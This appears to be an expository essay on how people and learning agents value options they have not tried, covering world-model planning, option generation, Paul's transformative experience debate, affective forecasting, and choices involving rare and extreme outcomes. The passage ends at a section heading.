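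These explanations are compatible, and Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open. A revaluation test also becomes harder to interpret, because an animal with a world model can fail it if its prediction is too vague. If watermelon has made someone ill but she predicts only something juicy and pleasant, the illness won't affect how she grades the choice. Long training might make a rat's predictions this vague, and the rat would then appear to be using a stored value.

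### Where prediction has to stop

The diner has predicted that D will probably be bitter, but she still has to decide what bitterness is worth. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the honey burns. If it doesn't, she trusts the plain rule from her earlier meals, which gives D a 10. She has eaten burnt food elsewhere and would score it about −5, so D is worth

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2

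Another diner, who grew up with black coffee and bitter greens, might give a bitter sauce a 5. With the same prediction, her expected rating for the dish is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The two women predict the same outcomes, but one should order the dish and the other should avoid it.

The first diner could try to justify her −5 by predicting further. If the sauce is bitter, she will leave most of the dish, so she will be hungry on the way home. But then she has to say how bad it is to be hungry. Each further prediction adds another fact that needs a grade, and this regress can only end at something she can already grade without predicting anything more.

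Dayan and Berridge describe the same problem using a tree. A planning agent imagines branching sequences of events that end in "leaves", which are outcomes with values. Those values usually come from memory. A salt-deprived rat that had only ever found strong salt nasty had no memory of it tasting nice, so the value of that outcome had to come from somewhere else.

An inborn standard can provide a new leaf. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds such a standard to a learning program: a drive that measures how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose the drive is the distance from the ideal salt level, and a squirt of salt water adds 4 units. If a rat is 10 units short, the squirt cuts the distance to 6, a gain of 4. If the rat is already at the ideal level, the squirt moves it 4 units away, a loss of 4. A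 rat that could predict the squirt's effect on its body could therefore tell whether it would be a gain or a loss the first time.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, let the state of the body rescale a learned value instead. In one form of their model, leaving out later rewards, the attraction of a cue is

r + log κ

Here r is the value the animal learned for the cue, and κ represents its present state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a cue with an r of −2 is still worth −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 50, the cue is worth −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, which reproduces the switch from disgust to desire. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped to write the model, say that it describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The brain must apply the new state to the salt lever and not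 to the sugar lever, so it must know which lever predicts which taste.

Computer programs can end the regress in other ways. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, has the rules built in, including the rule for who has won, so it can correctly score the end of any imagined game, even one unlike any it has played. Its successor MuZero has to learn to predict rewards from those it has received, so it can grade imagined outcomes only as well as it has learned to. The diner is mostly in MuZero's position, because she has no formula for working out in advance how much she will enjoy a dish, only some inborn reactions and a great deal of learning.

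On this view, the agent therefore still uses stored values, cases or general rules, but applies them to the predicted outcome instead of the option. This is often an improvement, because the outcomes are more familiar than the option. The diner has never had dish D, but she has had burnt food. The approach fails when the predicted outcome is as new to her as the option.

### Planning a few steps and reading off a value

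An agent usually has to stop predicting well before a final outcome because there are too many sequences to follow. In *depth-limited planning*, it can look a few steps ahead and then use the stored value of the state it would reach, as Samuel's checkers program did. With four actions available at each step, looking two steps ahead instead of five cuts the number of sequences from 1,024 to 16.

If an agent discounts later reward, the stored values at the end of its search affect its choice less the further ahead it looks. Suppose the value at the end is wrong by 5 points and each step of delay reduces the weight of what follows by 10%. The mistake changes the value of the plan by 4.5 points if the agent looks one step ahead, 3.0 points if it looks five steps ahead, and 1.7 points if it looks ten. But longer predictions are less reliable, so beyond some point looking further adds more error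 than it removes.

When an option is unfamiliar, the best point to stop looking ahead may depend on where the familiar outcomes are. Someone offered a job in a city she has never visited has no stored value for living there, so if she stopped at that step she would have to guess. If she thinks one step further, she finds a long commute, a larger flat and a long way to her parents' house, and she knows quite well how she feels about each. A different plan could start with familiar steps and lead to something she knows nothing about, and a shallower search would then look more reliable than it was.

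Fear can also stop the search early. Dayan and Berridge cite work suggesting that people and animals cut off a line of thought when it leads to something unpleasant, which can make them miss a good plan. For example, a person imagining a visit to the dentist might stop when she gets to the drill. She may value the drilling accurately, but she never considers the years without toothache that would follow.

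### How options come to mind

Stored values may also influence a choice before any prediction starts. A restaurant menu lists dish D, but someone deciding what to cook at home could make thousands of dishes and will think of only a few. Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people think of options that have generally been good in the past, then use what they know about the present situation to choose among them.

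They first simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out what one action is worth in the present situation takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it has time for one perfect choice. If it always uses stored values to pick a single action and takes it without evaluating it, it can act 41 times, but often badly. If it evaluates five actions each time, it can make 34 fairly good choices. The best number to evaluate was between 2 and 12 when an action's general value was an imperfect guide to its present value, and choosing the candidates by stored value worked much better than choosing them at random.

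To see whether people do this, Morris and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. Participants chose something to cook, then listed every food that had come to mind. Among the 185 people in the analysis, 66% of the foods that came to mind were ones they liked more than average, but only 49% were more suitable than average for the occasion. Of the foods they finally chose, 85% were more suitable than average, and how much people generally liked a food had no detectable effect on the choice.

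People also eat their favourite foods often, so habit alone might bring those foods to mind. In a further study, Morris and colleagues asked how often people ate each food. Both liking and frequency affected which foods came to mind, but liking had nearly three times the influence.

Other experiments used the names of the months, so that the researchers could set the values themselves. Participants first learned how many points each month earned, from 1 to 12. Later they had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task to which the old points were irrelevant. Months that had earned more were still somewhat more likely to come to mind. In the first experiment, the estimated odds of coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a month worth 12 points as for one worth 1. Once people were considering a month, its old points made no clear difference to whether they chose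 it.

The effect was small and not entirely consistent. The very worst months also came to mind more than mediocre ones, and the researchers found no clear effect of value when all the months lost points instead of earning them. The researchers also relied on people's memory of what they had just considered. The month studies are more convincing about cause than the food studies because the points were random, but they are less convincing about everyday choices.

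If Morris and colleagues are right, even an agent with a good world model may never predict the outcome of an unprecedented option, because the option has no record of success to bring it to mind. Menus, advertisements and other people's suggestions matter partly because they present such options to people who wouldn't have thought of them.

### What imagining an outcome can teach

So far, the world model has supplied facts that the agent already knew or could work out. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, argue that imagining can also give people new knowledge. They use a puzzle about two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, filled with water to the same level. If someone tips both at the same rate, which spills first?

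People often get this wrong when they reason about it. If they close their eyes, hold out their hands as though holding the glasses and imagine tipping them until the water spills, they often correctly answer that the wide glass spills first. Most of them aren't doing geometry, and they may not be able to explain their answer. Geometry gives the same answer, since a half-full glass that is as wide as it is tall starts to spill at 45 degrees and a narrower one has to tilt further.

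Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that simulation differs from observation because nothing new comes in from outside, and from ordinary inference because the person may have no access to the reasons for the answer. Their example of a golfer shows why the first difference matters. When she imagines a swing, she finds out where the ball would go according to her own sense of the movement. If that sense is biased to the left, every imagined ball will land too far left, and only real swings can reveal the mistake.

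Practice in imagination can still improve a world model if the agent combines it with real feedback. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a learning method called Hallucinated Replay. When a program predicts the wrong situation, the method corrects that prediction and also trains the program to predict, from the wrong situation, what really happened next. The program learns to recover from its errors, even when it has predicted a situation that could never occur. This helps most when the program's world model has the wrong structure and better numbers alone wouldn't fix it.

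The diner could use simulation to grade D. If she vividly imagines a mouthful of hot, bitter sauce, she may notice that she recoils, although she had no opinion about such sauces a moment earlier. She may not be able to say what her reaction is based on. Like the golfer, she has learned about her own model. She has learned how her evaluator responds to the taste she imagined, and she could feel differently about the real taste.

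### Letting the world model forecast success

In all these cases, the world model predicts what will happen and the evaluator grades it. An agent's evaluator might instead learn to rely more on the world model. Suppose the agent often thinks about whether a plan will achieve its goals, and its forecasts of success are usually right. An evaluator that learns from experience could then come to give a high value to any plan with a good forecast, without needing any other information about the plan.

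This would be very useful for unprecedented plans. A simple evaluator has no experience of a complicated new scheme, but the world model may be able to predict quite accurately whether it will work. This approach could also help with plans that have too many steps to keep in mind at once. The agent could estimate how much each intermediate goal contributes to the final one, and the evaluator could respond to that estimate.

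It may not be needed for ordinary plans, though. Suppose someone is considering picking the lock of a cabinet to get the sweets inside. If she expects the plan to work, she clearly pictures herself eating sweets soon. If she doubts it, the picture is faint. An evaluator that gives high grades to thoughts of eating sweets will then grade the plausible plan higher, without using any forecast of success.

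A forecast wouldn't end the regress either, because a forecast of success needs a definition of success, and that definition has to matter to the agent. Someone could define her "utility" as the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons and accurately predict which plans would increase it, but she still wouldn't care about any of those plans. The words "this will achieve my goals" can motivate her only because goals she has achieved before were connected with things she found good.

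A person's world model and evaluator can also value an outcome differently once they are connected. She may calculate that saving 1,000 lives is 1,000 times as good as saving one, while her evaluator reacts only a little more strongly to the larger number. She will treat the two plans as nearly equal if she goes by her immediate reaction. But if her evaluator has learned to rely on the calculation, she will strongly prefer the plan that saves 1,000, and her choice will depend heavily on whether her world model has described her goals correctly.

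## Fifth view: some outcomes cannot be graded before they are lived through

The diner could grade a bitter sauce because she had eaten burnt food before. If she had never tasted anything bitter, she could still work out that the honey would burn, but not how much she would mind the taste. On the fifth view, people likewise cannot grade some of the most important outcomes in life until they have lived through them.

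The philosopher L. A. Paul made the best-known case for this view in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her summary of the book, *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), opens with an imaginary choice in which Dracula offers a woman a single chance to become a vampire. The woman has toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who all love their lives. A friend who has become a vampire is sure she would be happy too, but says she can't understand what is good about being one until she becomes one.

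### The argument in steps

Paul's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can find out what some kinds of experience are like only by having them.
2. When someone makes a big personal choice, the value of each outcome depends largely on what it would be like for her to live it.
3. If an outcome involves a kind of experience that is new to her, she therefore can't know its value beforehand, even roughly.
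4. Choosing rationally, in the ordinary sense, means comparing the values of the possible outcomes, so she can't make this choice rationally in that way.
5. The experience may also change what she cares about, and she would then have to decide whether to go by her present preferences or her future ones.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not learn any other way, and *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences. Trying Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul thinks having a first child is both for most people.

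*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) supports the first step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she still learns something when she first sees red. Before she leaves the room, she can't tell whether she will find red delightful or terrifying, or how strong the feeling will be.

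Paul argues that a person without children is in the same position. She can learn to change nappies by looking after a niece, but that doesn't cause the hormonal changes of pregnancy or show her what it is like to hold her own newborn. By the same argument, people who decide against children because they expect to dislike being parents could be right only by luck.

Paul argues that even decision rules that don't require probabilities still require values. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a restaurant in the American Midwest, a cautious customer can use this rule to order the steak instead of an unusual seafood dish, because she has eaten decent steak and bad seafood before. She can't apply it to Vegemite if she has never eaten anything like it. By this standard, dish D is an ordinary new dish, since the diner has experienced both heat and sweetness.

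The third step is the weakest. Paul accepts that if a woman had an exact physical duplicate who had already had a child, the duplicate could tell her what value to give the experience, although she still wouldn't know what it was like. So a person can learn how good an outcome is without knowing how it feels. Paul dismisses the duplicate as science fiction, but real people partly resemble one another, so the question is how close the resemblance has to be.

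### Averaging over the unknown value

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew treats the unknown value as one more uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to have a child can weight each value she might turn out to place on being a parent by its probability, as the diner did when she wasn't sure whether the honey would burn. She doesn't have to imagine how being a parent would feel in each case, because the calculation needs only a number for it.

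Suppose a large survey finds that 70% of people place a high value on being a parent and 30% a low one. Pettigrew says that a woman deciding whether to have a child, without other evidence, can reasonably be 70% confident that she would place a high value on it. If "high" is 8 on her own scale and "low" is −5, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−5) = 4.1. If she values a childless life at 3, she should have a child.

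This method needs reports from people who have had the experience, and a reason to think she is like them. Pettigrew accepts that she should abandon the 70% if she learns that the values of the people surveyed differ drastically from hers in every other part of life. She also has to convert their answers to her own scale, since what one parent calls a high value another might call moderate.

Paul's main objection is that a choice based on the survey would not be *authentic*, because it would not come from the person's own view of what she wants. Paul compares it to obeying a moral code one doesn't believe in. Pettigrew answers that someone who obeys such a code ignores her own values, whereas someone who reads the survey is trying to learn what her own values would be. This seems right, since a person who asks a friend with similar taste whether she would enjoy a film is still choosing by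 her own taste.

According to *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, Paul also concedes that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without having tried it, because science predicts its long-term effects so accurately. But if very accurate evidence about other people can justify a choice, fairly accurate evidence should give it some support.

In her *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul agrees that expert advice can supply the missing values, but adds that it can't give a person an understanding of the life they are choosing. That understanding matters because these choices often involve sacrifices. A blind man who gains his sight may find it harder to get around at first, and his family may treat him differently. Knowing what sight is like could help him understand why he should accept those difficulties. He can't know that beforehand, so he has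 to decide with the evidence he can get.

### Learning from people like oneself

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that people can grade an outcome they haven't lived through by learning how it went for others like them. What an experience is like depends on what happens and on what the person is like, and people can find out about both without having the experience. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child could look for parents who had similar temperaments, incomes and family support, and ask how things went for them.

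This amounts to choosing by similar past cases, other people's as well as her own, so it requires a good way to judge similarity. Paul doubts that anyone has one for parenthood. In 2015 she argued that researchers didn't yet know which characteristics made people better off with children, and that prospective parents had no special ability to tell.

The averages Paul cites don't favour having children. In one analysis of survey data, no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, whether the researchers grouped them by income, marital status, education or several other characteristics. Psychological studies were more mixed, and in one, fathers were more satisfied with their lives but mothers were not. Paul finds it bizarre that, if everyone followed the averages, Sally would have to stay childless even though she has always believed that a child would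 make her happy.

This is a good objection to relying on crude averages, but Sally's long-standing wish is also evidence about Sally. Researchers could test how well such wishes predict outcomes by following people who wanted children and people who didn't. The averages also don't show how happy the parents would have been without children, because many of the people surveyed chose whether to become parents.

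### Building the experience in imagination

Amy Kind argues that imagination can do more than Paul allows. A person can often build an unfamiliar experience out of familiar parts, as people seem to do with tea jelly. Someone without children may already know what it is like to go weeks without proper sleep, to worry about a sick relative and to love someone who depends on her. Villiger reports that philosophers who hold this view grant that people may be unable to imagine some experiences beforehand, such as being a vampire or seeing red for the first time.

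The person must therefore have experienced the parts and must also combine them correctly. Combining them is difficult because one part may change how another feels. The diner couldn't be sure what spice would do to a sweet dish for the same reason, and broken sleep may feel quite different when the baby is one's own.

Paul doubts that imagining an experience can tell us much about what it is like. She expects that a Vietnam veteran would disagree if someone claimed to know what fighting there was like from having seen a graphic film. He probably would, and with good reason. But someone deciding whether to enlist only needs to know whether combat would be much worse than staying at home, and a film might help her with that.

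### How well people predict their own feelings

Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson coined the term *affective forecasting* for predicting one's own feelings. As Quartz's *Why are we bad at predicting our happiness* explains, they documented an *impact bias* across dozens of studies. People expected promotions, exam results, sports results and break-ups to affect them more strongly than they did.

Some of this exaggeration may come from the questions. People may think a researcher is asking how they will feel about an event, but the researcher later asks how they feel in general. In experiments on an election and an exam grade, people accurately predicted how intensely they would feel about the event itself.

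If people can't imagine transformative experiences, their forecasts might be worse for those than for ordinary events. Mathony and Messerli (2024) tested this in *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting* by sorting 84 studies into the two kinds. People overestimated the effect on their happiness in both, by average amounts that did not differ significantly. Any difference was small enough for the researchers to treat the two as practically equal.

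This is a problem for Paul, but the average error can be small even when individual errors are large. If half the participants overestimated their future happiness by 3 points and the other half underestimated it by 3 points, the average error would be zero, although every forecast would be wrong. A person can correct for a constant overestimate, but not for errors that vary unpredictably from one person to the next. Paul can also reply that predicting how happy one will be is different from knowing what the experience is like.

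Research on illness gives Paul's view more support. Villiger reports that people with serious conditions such as paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people predict when imagining the same condition. Healthy people may be unable to imagine an illness they haven't had, as Paul would say. But they may also exaggerate its effects, as they do with ordinary events, or illness may change what patients care about. Whichever explanation is right, a healthy person predicting how she would rate her life with kidney failure should give a lot of weight to what patients say.

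Gilbert and colleagues compared imagination with other people's reports in two experiments published in 2009. In the first, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a personal profile. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. In the second, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Again, those who knew only how someone else had reacted made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the evaluation itself. Participants still believed that information about the event would be the better guide.

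A photograph and a profile give little information, and a five-minute date is unlikely to change anyone's core preferences. The woman who gave the report was a fellow student, so she was probably quite similar to the woman who used it. The experiments therefore support Pettigrew and Sharadin on ordinary new experiences, but they are much weaker evidence about parenthood.

### Whose preferences should count

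Even an accurate report comes from someone who has already changed. Paul asks readers to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards. Their apparent happiness would not be a good reason to have one. Similarly, the vampires' enthusiasm shows only that vampires like being vampires, not that a human should want to become one.

Pettigrew suggests giving a weight to the person's preferences at each time in her life:

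U = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₙuₙ

Here each u is how much she values an outcome at a particular time, and each β is how much that time counts. Suppose she currently values having a child at 2 but would value it at 9 as a parent. She values staying childless at 6, and that wouldn't change if she stayed childless. If her future preferences have weight w and her present ones 1 − w, having a child is worth 2 + 7w. She should have one if w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

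Pettigrew doesn't claim to know the right weights. One option is to give future preferences less weight the more they differ from present ones. This would let a left-wing voter ignore the right-wing views she might hold one day, which may seem reasonable. But it would also let someone reject parenthood mainly because she doesn't yet have a parent's preferences, which Pettigrew thinks would be a mistake. She could ask which preferences she would rather have, but her answer may change too.

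This part of Paul's argument holds up best, because learning more about parenthood wouldn't tell anyone which weights to use. But changing preferences are a problem even when an experience is easy to imagine. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that Paul's challenge succeeds only by appealing to problems decision theory already had, and that being unable to know what the experience is like adds no further problem.

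### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes that people stop trying to predict how good the new life would be and instead ask whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. Someone who has a child for this reason wants the discovery, whether it brings joy or suffering, while someone who decides against it prefers to remain who she is. Bykvist (2015) points out in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, that she means this to apply to all transformative decisions, including whether to join a war or become a doctor.

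The proposal has found few supporters. Villiger describes three objections from critics, including Bykvist and Stefánsson in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). First, if an unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, if the value of discovery depends on how the discovery feels, nobody can know it beforehand. Third, someone choosing between two new lives would make discoveries in either. Kauppinen adds in *What's So Great About Experience?* that more important things are at stake in these choices, such as what a person achieves.

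Choosing something to discover what it is like is easier to justify when the choice will come up again, as it does for a diner trying a new dish. A parent can't use what she learns to reverse the decision to have a child.

Some transformations are easier to judge because they happen gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of two people who have coffee, then dinner, and after decades together have changed in ways neither could have imagined. Neither the coffee nor the dinner was transformative, so they could judge each step from the one before. But their preferences may have shifted a little each time, so they could end up with a life they would once have rejected.

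### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A person deciding whether to have a child knows that parenthood is a possible outcome, but other outcomes may never have occurred to her. Decision theorists call it *awareness growth* when an agent discovers possibilities she had not considered, and Villiger notes that some philosophers see transformative experience as one example of it. Pettigrew's method requires the agent to list possible values and average over them. She could add an entry for "something I haven't thought of", but she would have to decide how good or bad it was likely to be.

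For everyday choices, she can usually ignore that entry. Someone eating a sandwich can't list everything that might happen as a result, but she understands sandwiches well enough, and people have eaten billions of them without disaster. She has much less to rely on when the effects of an action could spread over centuries.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. Such people would probably not have considered the benefits of science, and they might have tried to spread Christianity by force. A modern campaigner could make a similar mistake by telling people how intelligent pigs are. If her audience switches from pork to chicken, more animals may suffer, because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one pig.

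Such examples suggest that people are still missing considerations that would make an apparently good action bad. Sceptics conclude that people cannot assume their intuitions are reliable even about whether an action's distant effects are good or bad on balance. Unknown benefits might outweigh unknown harms, or the reverse, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly.

On this view, the value of an action with large distant effects is a range. Suppose the range is −20 to 60 and doing nothing is worth 0. The action is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but the two aren't equally good either. If they were, making the action 1 point better would make it the better choice. Here it would only change the range to −19 to 61, which still includes 0.

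Defenders of intuition reply that a guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be useful. Suppose an action will make the future either 100 points better or 100 points worse, and the agent's intuition that it will be better has a 55% chance of being right. The action's expected value is then 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. The sceptic answers that nobody knows the chance is 55%. If the evidence allows anything from 45% to 60%, the expected value could be anywhere from −10 to 20. An intuition can even be worse than chance if it is shaped by something other than the truth, such as what the agent's friends admire.

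Skilled forecasters can beat chance on complicated political questions, such as how long a war will last, without considering every way events might unfold. But wars depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, and forecasters can check their predictions afterwards. They have little comparable experience to draw on for the risks of advanced AI, and their probabilities for those risks can differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate.

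A more promising reply is that the effects of most actions fade over time. If they do, an agent who understands the near effects can often compare her options without knowing the distant ones. She can be confident, for instance, that listening to music for a minute is better than torturing someone for a minute. The sceptic agrees if only that minute counts, but argues that some small differences might become permanent, for example by affecting whether humanity survives. How likely that is remains an open question, and there is little direct evidence. Even if the distant effects can't settle the matter, the sceptic doesn't have to treat the two options as equally acceptable, because she can still refuse to torture anyone on grounds of conscience.

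## What people do with rare outcomes

If an outcome has a 1% chance of happening on each trial, the chance that it never happens in 20 trials is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Suppose a cyclist has a shortcut that is worth 1 point when it goes well and −200 when she crashes, which happens on 1% of trips. The shortcut's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so she would do better to take the main road, which is worth 0. After 20 trips, though, she probably hasn't crashed, and an evaluator that learned only from those crash-free trips would value the shortcut at 1, whether it kept a running average or remembered every trip.

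If she has crashed once in those 20 trips, her average is (19 − 200)/20 = −9.05, about nine times worse than the true average. Across many cyclists these errors cancel out, but most are too confident and a few are far too frightened. A cyclist needs 69 trips to have an even chance of crashing at least once, and 299 to have a 95% chance.

### The same gambles, read about or sampled

People can also learn about rare outcomes by reading. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Their doctor knows the same figure, but may have vaccinated children for years without seeing a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, suggest that this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about the vaccine.

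They tested the idea on 100 students in Haifa, who chose between two gambles at a time. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. After as many free presses as they wanted, they chose one button to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. If the table leaves out a gamble's second outcome, that outcome is 0.

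| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of −32 | −3 for sure | −32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of −4 | −3 for sure | 0 (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
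| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

Sampling made students more likely to choose a gamble when its rare outcome was bad and less likely when its rare outcome was good. The difference averaged 36 percentage points, and only the third pair's difference could easily have been due to chance. Students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warranted, while those who read descriptions chose as if rare outcomes mattered more, as *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, predicts for described gambles.

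Much of the difference arises because small samples often miss rare outcomes, as in the cyclist's case. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times, or about seven times per button. In the fifth pair, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Small samples also mislead people who do see the rare outcome. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, they should see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it fewer than two times and only about 323 will see it more than twice.

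The outcomes students had seen affected their choices. When a good rare outcome had turned up less often than its probability implied, 23% chose the gamble that offered it, compared with 58% when it had turned up at least as often as expected. When the rare outcome was bad, the figures were 92% and 50%.

### What remains when the samples are fair

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 datasets from experiments of this kind, in which 4,400 people made choices after sampling. The typical gap was much smaller than in the first experiment. Choices after reading and after sampling differed by an average of 9.7 points on a measure like the one in the table, and by 13.4 points on a measure based on how often prospect theory predicted the choice.

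The average combines two kinds of problem with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second. So a person choosing between two risky investments may not show the effect.

When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of choices. To test whether this explains the whole gap, researchers have made people draw 100 times, rigged the draws to match the true probabilities, or described to one person exactly what another had seen. The gap in these studies still averaged 14.8 points, with individual results from 3.5 to 26.1. This average isn't comparable with the overall 9.7, because most of these studies offered a choice between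 a gamble and a sure thing, where the ordinary gap is about 20.

These methods can make two people agree for a trivial reason. Someone who saw only zeros from a gamble will pass on a description of "0 for sure", and both people will then prefer a sure 3. Wulff and colleagues therefore also searched their data for people whose own draws happened to fall within a tenth of the true probabilities. They had enough of these people for six problems, and the gap remained in five.

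One possible cause of the remaining gap is *recency*, or giving the latest outcomes more weight. In the Haifa experiment, the average of a student's later draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the average of her earlier draws predicted only 59%. A running average with a fixed learning rate would have this effect. If the rate is 0.1, an outcome starts with 10% of the weight, which shrinks every turn and is below 1% after 22 turns. An outcome with a 1% chance therefore gets too much weight just after it happens and too little later. About 80% of the time, it hasn't happened in the last 22 turns, so the agent usually underrates it.

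Wulff and colleagues found a problem with this explanation. People gave more weight to recent outcomes when they chose when to stop drawing, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. A running average should favour recent outcomes in both cases. Fading memories don't explain the pattern either, because the fixed samples tended to be longer, so memories of them should have faded more.

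A third possibility is that recency comes from when people stop drawing. Someone who stops once a button looks clearly better will often stop just after that button has paid well, so her last draws will agree with her choice even if she weighted every draw equally. Wulff and colleagues showed in simulations that this can produce recency, but they don't regard the matter as settled.

Researchers also disagree about whether people underweight rare outcomes they have actually seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain underweighting. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, report that the gap reverses once they control for sampling biases. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. Small samples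 are therefore the one well-established cause of the gap. Something else probably contributes when people compare a gamble with a sure thing, but nobody has shown convincingly what it is.

### Extreme outcomes get too much weight

Rarity can't fully explain how experience affects people's choices, because experience also changes how they treat gambles with two equally likely outcomes. In Ludvig and Spetch's *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011), people who learned about such gambles from experience took more risks to make gains than to avoid losses, the opposite of what people usually do when they read about them.

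Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014), in *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience*, attribute this to the best and worst outcomes in the whole experiment, which seem to influence people more than the ones in between. Two of their experiments offered the same choice between 20 points for sure and an even chance of 40 or 0. In one, the remaining options included larger wins, so 0 was the worst result available. In the other, they included losses, so 40 was the best. People chose the gamble less often in the experiment with larger wins.

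An ordinary running average would hover around 20 in both experiments, so it can't explain the difference. It could if the agent learned faster from extreme outcomes. Suppose it learns twice as fast from a 40 as from a 0. Its value for the gamble will settle around the point where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

2 × (40 − V) = 1 × (V − 0), so V = 26.7

If the agent learns twice as fast from the 0 instead, V is 13.3. An agent that keeps this kind of average, with no memory of individual turns, would reject the gamble for the sure 20 in this setting but prefer the gamble in the other.

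Other evidence suggests that memory influences these choices. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, found that people recalled extreme outcomes more easily and overestimated how often they had happened. People with a stronger memory bias also tended to show a stronger bias in their choices. This correlation would be expected if people choose by recalling cases, but it could also arise if people who already like a gamble find its best result easier to recall.

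In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, Guo, Simonsen and colleagues report an experiment in which 277 people learned about options such as 25 points for sure or an even chance of 5 or 45. Extreme outcomes still swayed people when they made further choices without feedback after delays of up to seven days. Both a vivid memory and a distorted average could last a week, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

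A rare outcome is often extreme as well, so the two biases can have opposite effects on choice. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2024) separated them. For one group, the rare outcome was 0, in the middle of a set that ran from −40 to 40. For another, the rare outcomes were −40 and 40. Rarity and extremity influenced choice separately, and a model in which people decide from a small sample of past outcomes could reproduce both influences.

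### The worst train they ever missed

People also use atypical memories to predict their feelings. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005), in *The least likely of times*, tested this partly on passengers at a railway station, in a study that Jarrett (2005) describes in *Overestimating the impact of future events*. They asked some passengers to recall the worst time they had missed a train, and others to recall any time they had. The two groups rated the occasions they recalled as equally unpleasant. Similarly, sports fans who could recall any of their team's wins chose ones as enjoyable as those chosen by fans who had to recall the best.

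The passengers then predicted how they would feel if they missed a train that day. Those who had recalled "any" occasion made extreme predictions, while those who had deliberately recalled their worst made more moderate ones, apparently because they knew the memory was unusual and allowed for it.

This result is hard to explain with a running average, because the wording of a question about the past could not change the average of the passengers' experiences of missing trains. Individual memories explain it easily, because a person can take one case as typical or recognise it as an exception. The experiment shows that a single memory can drive a forecast. It is weaker evidence that people search for such a memory unprompted, because the researchers asked everyone to recall something before predicting.

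### Why favouring extremes can make sense

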